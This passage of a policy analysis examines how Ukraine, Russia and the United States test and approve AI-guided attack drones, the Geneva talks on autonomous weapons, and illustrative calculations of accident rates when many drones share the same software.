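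Next, the module enters the army's catalogue. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian authorities codify guidance modules in line with NATO standards, which gives each product a code that the whole army can use to order it. They treat the module as a separate component from the drone and issue guidelines for fitting and using it. A factory can then put one module on several types of drone, and the ministry presumably doesn't have to approve each pairing from scratch.

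The separation speeds up buying but makes any test of the module alone less reliable. A drone's ability to recognise a truck depends on its camera as well as its software, so a module that passes with a sharp digital camera may perform much worse on a drone with a cheap analogue one.

Modules can also reach the front without ministry approval. Drone makers have bought thousands directly from the software firms, and units and charities buy drones with their own money. Approval mainly determines what the ministry's budget can pay for.

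The best-documented Ukrainian test is the defence ministry's trial of September 2026, where a design passed if it hit a moving armoured vehicle in two out of three attempts. The ministry does not appear to have published a limit on how often a drone may lock on to the wrong object, or the results of any trial with civilian cars or Ukrainian troops in view. Such trials may exist, but an army at war has good reason to hide them, because the enemy would learn from the results where the software fails.

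CSIS found that soldiers could complete training on drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to one day. In half an hour, a soldier can learn to select a target, lock on and take back control, but will hardly have time to see a lock jump between two trucks or to learn how a target looks when the software has mislabelled it. Patriot crews in 2003 had far more training and still had not learned to spot a false alarm.

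The software changes after the training is over, because developers keep retraining their small models on new images. CSIS describes three sources for these images: firms' own combat flights, social media, and footage that the military selects from its larger collection and lets firms use inside a protected environment.

Combat footage mostly shows things that crews decided to attack. An ambulance that a pilot recognised and left alone may appear for a second at the edge of the picture, if at all. A model trained mainly on such footage gets many examples of army trucks but few of the civilian vehicles it most needs to tell apart from them. Developers can add civilian vehicles to the training data, as ZIR has done.

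Retraining can also make a model worse at tasks it used to do well. A model retrained to detect tanks under new camouflage nets may start to identify haystacks as tanks. The usual safeguard is a regression test, in which engineers run the new version on stored old cases and compare the results with the previous version's. Some Ukrainian firms probably do this routinely. Whether the ministry requires it before an update goes to the front is not public.

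A developer needs about 300 error-free trials to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model picks the wrong object less than 1 per cent of the time. This is because a model with a 1 per cent error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A developer who issues an update every three weeks produces about 17 versions a year. If each needs its own 300 trials, that makes about 5,100, more than anyone will fly for one module. Engineers could run that many on recorded video in an afternoon, but the video follows the original pilot's flight path, so it cannot show how the drone would have flown after a wrong choice.

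Ukraine makes up for some of this with feedback from the front. Crews tell developers what went wrong, and the government awards units points for strikes they document on video. Units spend the points on equipment through an online market run by Brave1. The scheme gives officials an enormous record of hits, but crews have no reason to upload strikes on the wrong target. It also puts drones without a link at a slight disadvantage, since they send back no video.

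### What Ukraine's ban covers

Ukrainian officials say that people decide on strikes. CSIS found in March 2025 that this was true in practice, but that no law or policy defined an autonomous weapon. It also reported that the military wanted as much autonomy as possible wherever it helped, with human input limited to the decision to attack.

By August 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibited fully autonomous operation and required a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media, an outlet with ties to the Ukrainian government. The outlet added that Ukraine still had no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. The rules only partly close the gap that CSIS described, because Ukraine does not seem to have defined the fully autonomous operation that they prohibit.

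Sources word the ban differently. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of target interception. Taken literally, that would outlaw many of the guidance modules the ministry buys, because they only steer the drone in that final stage. A requirement that a human verify the target fits Ukrainian practice much better. It allows a drone to continue to a target the pilot has locked on to after the link is lost, but forbids it to search for targets on its own.

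Even this version is hard to reconcile with the Crimea trials of self-targeting drones that Mykhailo Fedorov described in July. The ministry may exempt trials, or it may count a commander's choice of area as verification. In the second case, the ban would forbid very little. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there is clearly a need for clarity.

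A ban on self-targeting also depends on checks that drones comply with it. Inspectors could run a simple test on each software update by installing it on a drone, cutting the link to the operator, and flying the drone past a dummy vehicle to see whether it attacks. There is no public sign that the ministry requires such a test.

### How new drones reach Russian units

Russia's drones come partly from established companies such as ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, and partly from volunteer workshops that began by supplying particular units. A volunteer group in Novgorod developed the Knyaz Vandal fibre-optic drone. The workshops were quick to try new ideas, but they left the army with many incompatible designs of uneven quality. The defence ministry has since tried to bring drone units and their suppliers under central control. In November 2025 Russia announced that it had formed a separate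 drone branch of its armed forces.

Rubicon, a centre that the ministry set up in 2024, links the two systems. It tests new drones, trains crews and has its own detachments fighting at the front. This speeds up the correction of faults, because the soldiers who see a drone fail belong to the same organisation as the people who assess it. But the assessors also need battlefield successes, and a strike on a house beside the target does not count against them in the way that a missed supply truck does.

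Russia has not published its requirements for testing target recognition, if it has any. The early Lancet tracker and the AI-guided Molniya suggest that much of the testing happens in combat.

In September 2026, two months after the Zaporizhzhia strike, a Russian delegate in Geneva said that human control over autonomous weapons was important but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. The remarks appear in an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. On that view, Russia alone could decide whether the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone had enough control over it.

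### What the American directive requires

The United States has had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, in Directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 version, developers must verify the software and test the whole weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also look for unexpected behaviour. An attack drone would need trials with jamming, spoofing, decoys and ordinary traffic, and Patriot would have needed trials with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

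The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out the senior review before formal development. For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon does not routinely publish these decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often the officials reject a weapon.

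Retesting is where the US process differs most from what Ukraine has made public about its own. When developers change the software of a weapon that has passed its operational tests, they must run regression tests to make sure that the change has not degraded its safety features. If the changes substantially alter the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment, the weapon needs a new senior review. A module that gets a new model every few weeks would need almost continuous testing, and adding a new class of targets could require another senior review.

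The 2012 edition also addressed jamming by barring unmanned semi-autonomous weapons that lost their link from attacking any target that an authorised person had not selected.

The directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A US force in Ukraine's position would probably ask for the waiver within weeks, and the safety of its autonomous weapons would then depend on how much testing the developers had already done.

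| | Ukraine | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| How drones and modules reach units | Ministry purchases, and direct purchases by drone makers and units | Ministry purchases, volunteer workshops, trial units | Purchasing programmes, and since 2025 direct purchases by some commanders |
| Test that the weapon hits | Two hits in three attempts in the September 2026 trial | Not public | Required, in realistic conditions |
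| Test for attacks on the wrong object | None published | None published | Required as part of limiting failures |
| New tests after a software change | None published | None published | Required |
| Rule on weapons that choose targets | Ministry ban on fully autonomous operation | Each state decides the form of human control | Allowed after two senior reviews |

Missing public information is weaker evidence than a written rule, so the table probably makes the United States look better than it should. Patriot's record also suggests this.

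The American rules may soon change, since in June 2026 the president ordered an update that was due in September. In an August article in Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako still described the 2023 text as in force. He wanted a further memorandum on when commanders may take people out of the decision, because the requirement for "appropriate" human judgement is ambiguous when jamming cuts the link to the operator. He also warned that software updates could spread through units faster than doctrine could follow.

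### Faster purchases at the Pentagon

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from about 94 people to 46, saying that much of its work was redundant. The Army, Navy and Air Force run most trials through their own test organisations, while the office oversees this testing and reports to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, it also evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standard for realistic testing. The cut left about half as many people to apply the directive, whose wording did not change.

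In July 2025 Hegseth allowed colonels and Navy captains to buy small drones for their units, and told the services to treat these drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. The Drone Dominance Program followed, with about 1 billion dollars to spend over four rounds. Its organisers planned to order 30,000 one-way attack drones at about 5,000 dollars each in the first round and 150,000 at about 2,300 dollars each in the last, with fewer suppliers each round. In the first contest, held at Fort Benning in Georgia in February 2026, military operators flew the competing drones.

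This is much closer to Ukrainian practice than to the Patriot program. Soldiers try the product early, poor designs drop out, and the army buys again a few months later. Jeffrey Ding recommended this kind of buying after studying the 2003 shootdowns. The scale is still small, since 30,000 drones would last Ukraine a few days.

These are mainly drones that people fly, so the senior review does not apply to them. If a unit that already owned thousands of them later received software that finds targets, the drones would need the review, but someone would first have to notice that the update had changed their category.

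In 2026 the Pentagon reorganised its drone work, also with the aim of speed. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had put offensive and defensive unmanned systems under a single portfolio manager who reports directly to the department's leadership. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming it up, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). One organisation responsible for all these weapons could keep a single record of failures. Patriot's test and training offices were separate and did not manage to get its failures corrected. A single organisation could also push hard to buy more of these weapons.

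Counter-drone weapons deserve the closest watch. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy process for approving and buying them. Directive 3000.09 already exempts many defensive weapons from senior review, though not from testing, if an operator supervises them and they protect a base or a crewed vehicle from sudden or massed attacks. But a gun or interceptor that fires by itself near an airfield faces the same problem Patriot faced in Kuwait, where there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy ones, and it now has a quicker route into service than Patriot had.

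### Legal review under Article 36

Most countries must also determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 does not let officials waive that review.

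A reviewer first checks whether the weapon is unlawful by nature, for example because nobody can direct it at a military target. A reviewer can judge a rifle on its own, but the answer for a drone that picks its own targets depends on how often the software mistakes a civilian van for a military one, in what surroundings, and whether a commander can confine the search to places where such mistakes would do less harm. Lawyers need test results as well as a specification to judge this, so a country that does not test how often the weapon picks the wrong target cannot review it properly.

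The review covers the weapon, not each attack. A lawyer could reasonably approve the Zaporizhzhia drone for use against an isolated fuel depot, but that approval would not be a defence for a commander who sent it to a petrol station in a city.

Article 36 has two weaknesses for weapons that run on software. First, it applies to a "new" weapon but does not state when a change to an old weapon makes it new. A module running its twentieth model may behave quite differently from the version a lawyer approved. Second, no outside body checks the reviews. A state can do them in secret, do them badly or skip them, and because few states publish their reviews, other governments would not find out.

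### The talks in Geneva

Governments have tried to fill these gaps in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. An expert group there spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on the possible contents of an agreement. Its draft of 18 December 2025, published as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how far it had got on testing. ("GGE on LAWS" is the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

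Under the draft, states should review any update or other change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. They should also test weapons, including with realistic simulations of the places where the weapons will operate, and take steps against automation bias. Another clause would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings through machine learning while in use, unless a person intervened.

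The word "significant" is vague. If each of 17 updates a year changes the error rate only slightly, a ministry could call none of them significant and never review their combined effect. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted the word removed because it invited permissive readings. It also argued that every provision meant to prevent harm should be a legal requirement in a binding instrument.

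The group's draft used "should" for testing by states but "must" for other duties, including having effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war. That duty would be difficult to meet for a drone like the later V2U unless the army planned before launch how to record the result.

The draft would probably have covered the Zaporizhzhia Molniya. A weapon counted as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, so entering the petrol station's position and a list of objects would not have excluded the Molniya.

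Delegations kept changing the text until the group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, along with the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability".

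Tests measure a weapon's predictability and reliability, and investigators need traceability after an accident. Without a reference to design and development, the rules focus more on the moment of use, when the software's faults are already in place. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that the report still contained measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's likely effects. He called the report a "monumental result". Austria's delegate said it fell well short of expectations, with important paragraphs deleted at the last minute.

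The report went to the convention's review conference in November. By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding agreement. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its members and enough to win a majority vote. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block any decision.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened over five days. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30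 a.m.

The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, missing the 2026 deadline that Guterres had set. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account naturally focuses on the obstruction. But the agreed wording supports his main point, since it commits nobody to binding rules.

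The result does not change how Ukraine, Russia or the United States tests weapons before 2028, and a consensus rule lets any of them refuse again then. Supporters of a treaty can negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks inside it had disappointed them. Russia and the United States joined neither ban. Ukraine joined the mine treaty but moved to leave it in 2025, under pressure from the Russian advance.

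## Whether mass and haste make an unintended engagement more likely

Armies are adding drones much faster than governments are agreeing on rules for testing them. Warnings about this combination often merge a claim about mass with a claim about haste. The first is that an army that launches enough drones will eventually hit something it did not mean to hit. This is true of even the best-tested weapon, because a small chance of error on each flight adds up over many flights. The second is that a drone rushed into service is more likely to go wrong on each flight, which can only be established with evidence.

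### Accidents from numbers alone

Call the accident rate p and the number of uses N. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p. If no use affects any other, the chance that all N go well is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nobody has published a measured accident rate for any drone in this war, so the rates here are illustrative. If a weapon causes an accident once in 100,000 uses on average, a thousand uses carry about a 1 per cent chance of at least one accident, and 300,000 uses, within the range of what Ukraine launches in a month, carry about a 95 per cent chance. A weapon with an accident rate ten times higher, used a thousand times, carries about a 10 per cent chance.

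Each cell in the table gives the chance of at least one accident, with the average number of accidents in brackets.

| Accident rate | 1,000 uses | 30,000 uses | 300,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% (0.001) | 3% (0.03) | 26% (0.3) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% (0.01) | 26% (0.3) | 95% (3) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% (0.1) | 95% (3) | Almost 100% (30) |

An army with the safer weapon can therefore be far more likely to have an accident, because it launches more. Its accidents also come sooner. If 1 launch in 100,000 causes an accident, the first accident comes after 100,000 launches on average, which takes about eight years at 1,000 launches a month and ten days at 300,000. A cluster of accidents soon after an army expands its fleet is not in itself a sign that the weapon got worse.

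In a large fleet, the chance of at least one accident is a poor measure of safety. Over 300,000 uses, a tenfold increase in the accident rate raises that chance only from 95 to nearly 100 per cent, but it raises the average number of accidents from 3 to 30.

Showing that the rate of unintended engagements is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without one, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. No peacetime programme flies that many, so the evidence could come only from use in war, and only if someone records what the drones hit.

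The result also depends on whether accidents are counted per launch or per target destroyed. If guidance lets crews use a fifth as many drones for each target, the accident rate per launch could rise fivefold without increasing accidents per target destroyed. Civilians would benefit from this efficiency only if the army launched fewer drones as a result, and Ukraine's purchases suggest it will launch more.

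### Errors that a whole fleet shares

The formula treats each launch as independent of the others. That is reasonable for errors caused by gusts, faulty motors and tired pilots, but not for software errors, because an army installs the same model on thousands of drones.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, based much of his 2016 argument on this point. He treats risk as the probability of a failure together with its consequences. The consequences are set by how much damage a weapon can do before a person corrects it, which depends on its warhead, number of shots, reach and the delay before anyone can step in. For a fleet, he adds up the damage that every weapon of the same type could do, since a flaw in one is probably present in all. He warns that autonomous weapons could cause "mass fratricide", with large numbers attacking friendly forces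 at once, even if each fails less often than a weapon under human control.

At the same average accident rate, faults shared across a fleet make accidents rarer but much larger. In a hypothetical example, two fleets each launch 1,000 drones with an average accident rate of 1 in 100,000. In one fleet, accidents are independent, so there is a 1 per cent chance of at least one, and a second is very unlikely. In the other, all the drones run the same software version. One version in 10,000 has a fault that makes a tenth of launches go wrong, and the rest are faultless, so the average rate is still 1 in 100,000 (1/10,000 × 1/10). The chance of any accident is only about 0.01 per cent, a hundred times lower, but a fleet with the faulty version has about 100 accidents. When faults are shared, a long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence about how bad the next one will be.

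Such a fault can stay hidden until many weapons encounter the same conditions. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the problem. Similarly, a drone model trained on summer footage could fail on every drone along the front on the morning of the first snow.

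Scharre contrasts this with people, who differ so much that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He is right about lapses of attention, but training can teach many people the same error, as the US Army's did with Patriot crews.

When drones share a software fault, the number of software versions matters more than the number of drones. If 40 Ukrainian teams each issued 17 versions a year, there would be 680 versions. If one version in 10,000 were bad, the chance of at least one bad version in a year would be about 7 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for a single team. But a bad version would reach only one team's drones, and it would last only about three weeks if the next update removed the fault. An army that buys one standard module and rarely changes it is less likely to get a bad version but would suffer far more from one. The Pentagon's drone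 programme, which uses fewer suppliers in each successive round, would be moving towards that kind of standardisation if its drones later received targeting software.

Variety among competing products gives less protection against shared errors than it appears to, because developers who start from the same freely available detector, or train on the same library of battlefield video, may build the same blind spot into their products.

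The risk of an unintended engagement depends on a weapon's search time as well as its software. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar transmitters. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position its crew already knows or suspects, while the Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. With the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to come across something it should not attack. The difference is larger still between a TFL-1 module, which steers for 18 seconds, and a V2U, which can fly for up to an hour.

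Each of these weapons destroys itself, so it can hit at most one wrong target, and a crew that notices a fault can stop launching. But the Russian side may not notice a fault in a V2U that has no radio link. Russia reportedly launched 30 to 50 V2Us a day in 2025. At that rate, 300 to 500 would have flown with a fault that took ten days to discover.

### Why haste might raise the rate

Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz described a "race to the bottom" on safety in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). When two rivals each expect the other to field a new weapon first, both have a reason to shorten their tests. Scharre and Horowitz did not call this an arms race, because military spending on AI was still modest and adoption looked fairly routine.

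They expected the pressure to be greatest just before and during wars, when delay can lead to deaths. One of their examples is poison gas in the First World War, which competition may have brought into use sooner. Another is Germany's decision in the Second World War to divert money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. The German case is better evidence that haste wastes money than that it causes accidents.

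Several features of the war in Ukraine could raise the accident rate. Brief trials without civilian traffic leave some errors undiscovered, and frequent retraining makes their results outdated.

Pilots with little training are less likely to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose the software locks on to the wrong object once in 50 attacks. If an experienced pilot notices nine times out of ten and breaks off, 1 attack in 500 goes wrong. If a pilot with half an hour's training notices half the time, 1 in 100 goes wrong, even though the software is the same. If jamming cuts the link at the moment of lock, nobody can break off the attack, and the rate is 1 in 50.

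The battlefield also changes faster than the training images. Horowitz and Scharre call AI systems brittle, meaning they can do well in the setting they were built for and fail badly outside it. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe the same problem in civilian robots as a "reality gap" between the simulations used in training and the physical world. In war the enemy widens this gap on purpose with nets, decoys and new vehicles. Requiring a minimum confidence score does not reliably solve the problem. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as familiar objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

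This explains how haste could raise the rate of unintended engagements, and there is some evidence that faulty weapons reached combat, including the Lancet whose lock slipped to a pile of debris and the AI-guided Molniya that Russia tested over a city. It is much harder to show that a slower programme would have done better, because no army has fielded a similar drone slowly in the same war. Patriot's long development did not prevent the shootdowns of 2003.

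### Research since 2025

Later authors have mostly repeated the argument about haste or added conditions to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists racing among the factors that make every kind of AI risk worse, because it creates pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses the drone war as a test case. Each side had an overwhelming incentive to match the other's drones, and years of pre-war talks about governing weapons made no difference once the competition intensified. This is good evidence about mass but weaker evidence about haste, since an army can build millions of drones and still test them well.

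Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine whether smaller wars make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI. One way this could happen is that war favours hasty deployment over safety. They judge this route "plausible but highly conditional" and do not estimate its size. The effect depends on how much performance and speed an army gives up for safety, and on how strongly it prefers reliable weapons anyway. They have in mind systems far more capable than a drone's recognition model, but the same two conditions matter for drones too.

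An army has good reason to fix errors that waste a warhead, as when the Molniya hit a wall, and haste delays the correction only a little. War probably does more harm to safety when an error doesn't hurt the army. If a drone hits a civilian van that its software labelled as military, the crew may report a success, and making the software more cautious will cause it to miss some real targets.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives a reason why the danger might fade. He writes about nuclear weapons, where there is almost no evidence yet, but his account of trust is more general. Early in a technology's life, people tend to believe it works better than it does, so they stop looking for errors. Later, it may work better than they believe, and they trust it too little. He adds that decision-makers who see AI as risky may use it more cautiously.

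Experience in this war fits the point about caution better than it fits the order of events. Ukraine's defence ministry banned fully autonomous operation, and Kokhanovskyy's self-targeting project stalled for two years after its test. But Ukrainian soldiers' mixed reviews of their guidance modules in 2025 suggest that they did not begin by trusting them too much. If early success makes drone crews complacent, as it did the US Army with Patriot, the risky period may come once modules hit their targets three times out of four and pilots stop expecting mistakes.

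### Reasons the rate could stay low

Combat can expose faults that peacetime trials miss, and developers in Ukraine can correct them within weeks. Suppose a rushed module starts at 1 accident in 1,000 uses and each monthly update halves the rate, while a carefully tested module stays at 1 in 10,000. At 10,000 uses a month, the rushed module causes ten accidents in the first month and the careful one causes one. By the fifth month, the rushed module is safer. It causes about 20 accidents in total, as many as the careful module causes in 20 months.

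This result depends on crews seeing errors and reporting them. Ukraine's points system gives crews little reason to report errors, and they cannot see what a drone without a link does.

Most AI-guided drones still attack an object that a person chose. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one military AI system does not always apply to another, and it would be a mistake to apply worries about a drone that searches for an hour to a module that steers for 18 seconds. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) went further, judging that the commonly feared problems with AI weapons pose a low real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire, because armies use weapons within a larger process that includes other decisions and checks.

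CNA's argument fits a planned air strike better than a three-person drone crew under fire. It also assumes that the process is meant to select lawful targets, whereas at Zaporizhzhia the Russian operators chose the petrol station. Where a person approves each target, the incentives may favour agreeing with the AI. Andrew Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that an operator who agrees with the AI and is right keeps everyone happy, while one who overrules it and is right changes nothing in the end. Any protection human choice offers may also shrink soon. NPR reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

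Yaroslav Azhnyuk of the drone manufacturer The Fourth Law told NPR that its drones were no more likely to stage a "Terminator uprising" than a warehouse full of artillery shells. This is a fair answer to people who fear a machine rebellion, but accidents can happen without one. The comparison with shells is more useful for judging the danger to bystanders.

If 30 shells fired at a truck scatter over a circle 100 metres in radius, they endanger about 31,000 square metres. A guided drone that can hurt people within 10 metres endangers about 310 square metres, a hundredth of that area. This advantage applies when a pilot has chosen the truck, and it can disappear if the drone searches for people on its own.

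A Lancet or a V2U also carries a warhead of at most about 3 kg, so one mistake usually kills fewer people than a stray missile would. In Scharre's terms, the hazard is lower even if the accident rate is not. But some targets, such as propane tanks, would add their own explosion, and the same Nvidia computers are already turning up in Russian cruise missiles. The low price of small drones also encourages armies to use more of them, and many small accidents can kill as many people as one large one.

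### How often drones go astray without AI targeting

Judging whether AI targeting makes accidents more likely requires knowing how often drones already go wrong without it, and only rough figures exist for piloted drones. At hit rates of 30 to 50 per cent, at least half of a typical FPV unit's drones miss their targets, many of them because of jamming. Nobody has published how many of these exploded beside someone the pilot had not meant to attack.

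Long-range drones that follow a programmed route are better documented, because some crossed borders. By early December 2026, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen in Estonia, according to Defence Minister Martin Herem in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Ukraine told Estonia it had not deliberately routed drones through the country. Herem saw no reason to doubt this, because Ukraine had used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia in the same period.

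If "thousands" means 5,000, about 1 drone in 130 strayed into Estonia and 1 in 830 came down there. If it means 10,000, the rates are about 1 in 260 and 1 in 1,700. Most of these drones harmed nobody, so they were navigation failures, not unintended engagements. The only one in Herem's account that hit a building struck the chimney of the Auvere power plant on 25 March. That one strike gives a rate of 1 in 5,000 to 10,000, which is 10 to 20 times the 1 in 100,000 in the illustration above, with no known AI targeting involved.

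The true rate of straying is certainly higher. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and the count excludes drones that strayed over Russia, Latvia or Finland without entering Estonia. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) gives the Estonian air force commander's account of about a dozen drones near the border on the night of 1 September. One flew towards the city of Narva but turned back before reaching Estonia, so it is not among the 39. Another crossed into south-eastern Estonia half an hour later. The same day, a resident of Romania found a damaged drone while Russia was attacking Ukraine.

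These failures are not independent either. The 39 entries from 25 March to 27 November fell on 12 days, whereas entries spread at random over those 248 days would have fallen on about 36. This is partly because Ukraine attacks in waves, but one false satellite signal or one mistake copied into several route files can also send a group of drones astray. On 11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). One of them crossed Lithuania and Latvia before it reached Estonia, and Herem had no confirmed explanation for its route.

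Official findings on the causes are cautious. Herem named human or technical errors in setting routes, and Russian air defences, which may have jammed, spoofed or damaged the drones. The Auvere case is the best official example of an unintended hit, but Estonian prosecutors closed it in October without establishing the drone's origin or exactly what had happened, as Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reported. The collision and explosion had destroyed too much of the drone. Herem counts it among the Ukrainian drones, which is likely given the attacks nearby.

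Visual navigation should reduce this kind of accident, since it does not depend on satellite signals. But a stray drone that also chooses its own targets may do more harm. A drone with a preset aim point that drifts into Estonia will probably fly on until it crashes or runs out of power. One that searches for fuel tanks could find Estonian ones, unless its developers had confined the search to the planned area and the drone could detect that it had left that area.

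Horowitz proposes an agreement to share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. He models it on the 1972 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. Russia and Ukraine are unlikely to sign one during the war, but Ukraine and its neighbours already exchange explanations after a drone strays, and they could also share what the drone's software was searching for.

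### Friendly fire and the missing records

As of early December 2026, no AI-guided drone had been publicly documented attacking its own side in this war. The closest recorded event was in NORDA's test, when the cursor passed over the pilot's own van.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there were none. Armies have little reason to publicise such accidents, and the explosion usually destroys the evidence. A truck burning behind Ukrainian lines could have been hit by a Russian drone or by a Ukrainian one whose lock slipped, and its unit may blame the Russians without investigating. The British public learned how a Patriot shot down the Tornado because the missile and the aircraft belonged to different countries, and Britain held its own inquiry and published a summary.

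Kempkey and colleagues name three difficulties in containing AI failures in a war: observing them, identifying their causes, and intervening in time. The first two already apply to drones, though they treat all three as speculative problems of future systems. Investigators can rarely tell from a crater whether the pilot, the software or a jammer was responsible.

Calculating a useful accident rate would require a record of every launch, including failed ones. Each record would need to include whether a person or the software chose the target, the software version, when the link broke and what the drone hit. Whenever a drone lost its link, a second drone would have to film the result. The army would also need the same records for piloted drones in the same area, because a difference in accident rates might otherwise come from the terrain, the jamming or the skill of the crews. Commanders would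 have to write down the intended target before launch, because a mistaken strike could look intended under a broad order.

Neither army has published data like this. If piloted drones hit something unintended once in 1,000 launches and guided drones did so twice in 1,000, an army would need about 23,500 recorded launches of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. Ukraine launches that many drones in a few days, so collecting the data would not take many flights by the standards of this war.
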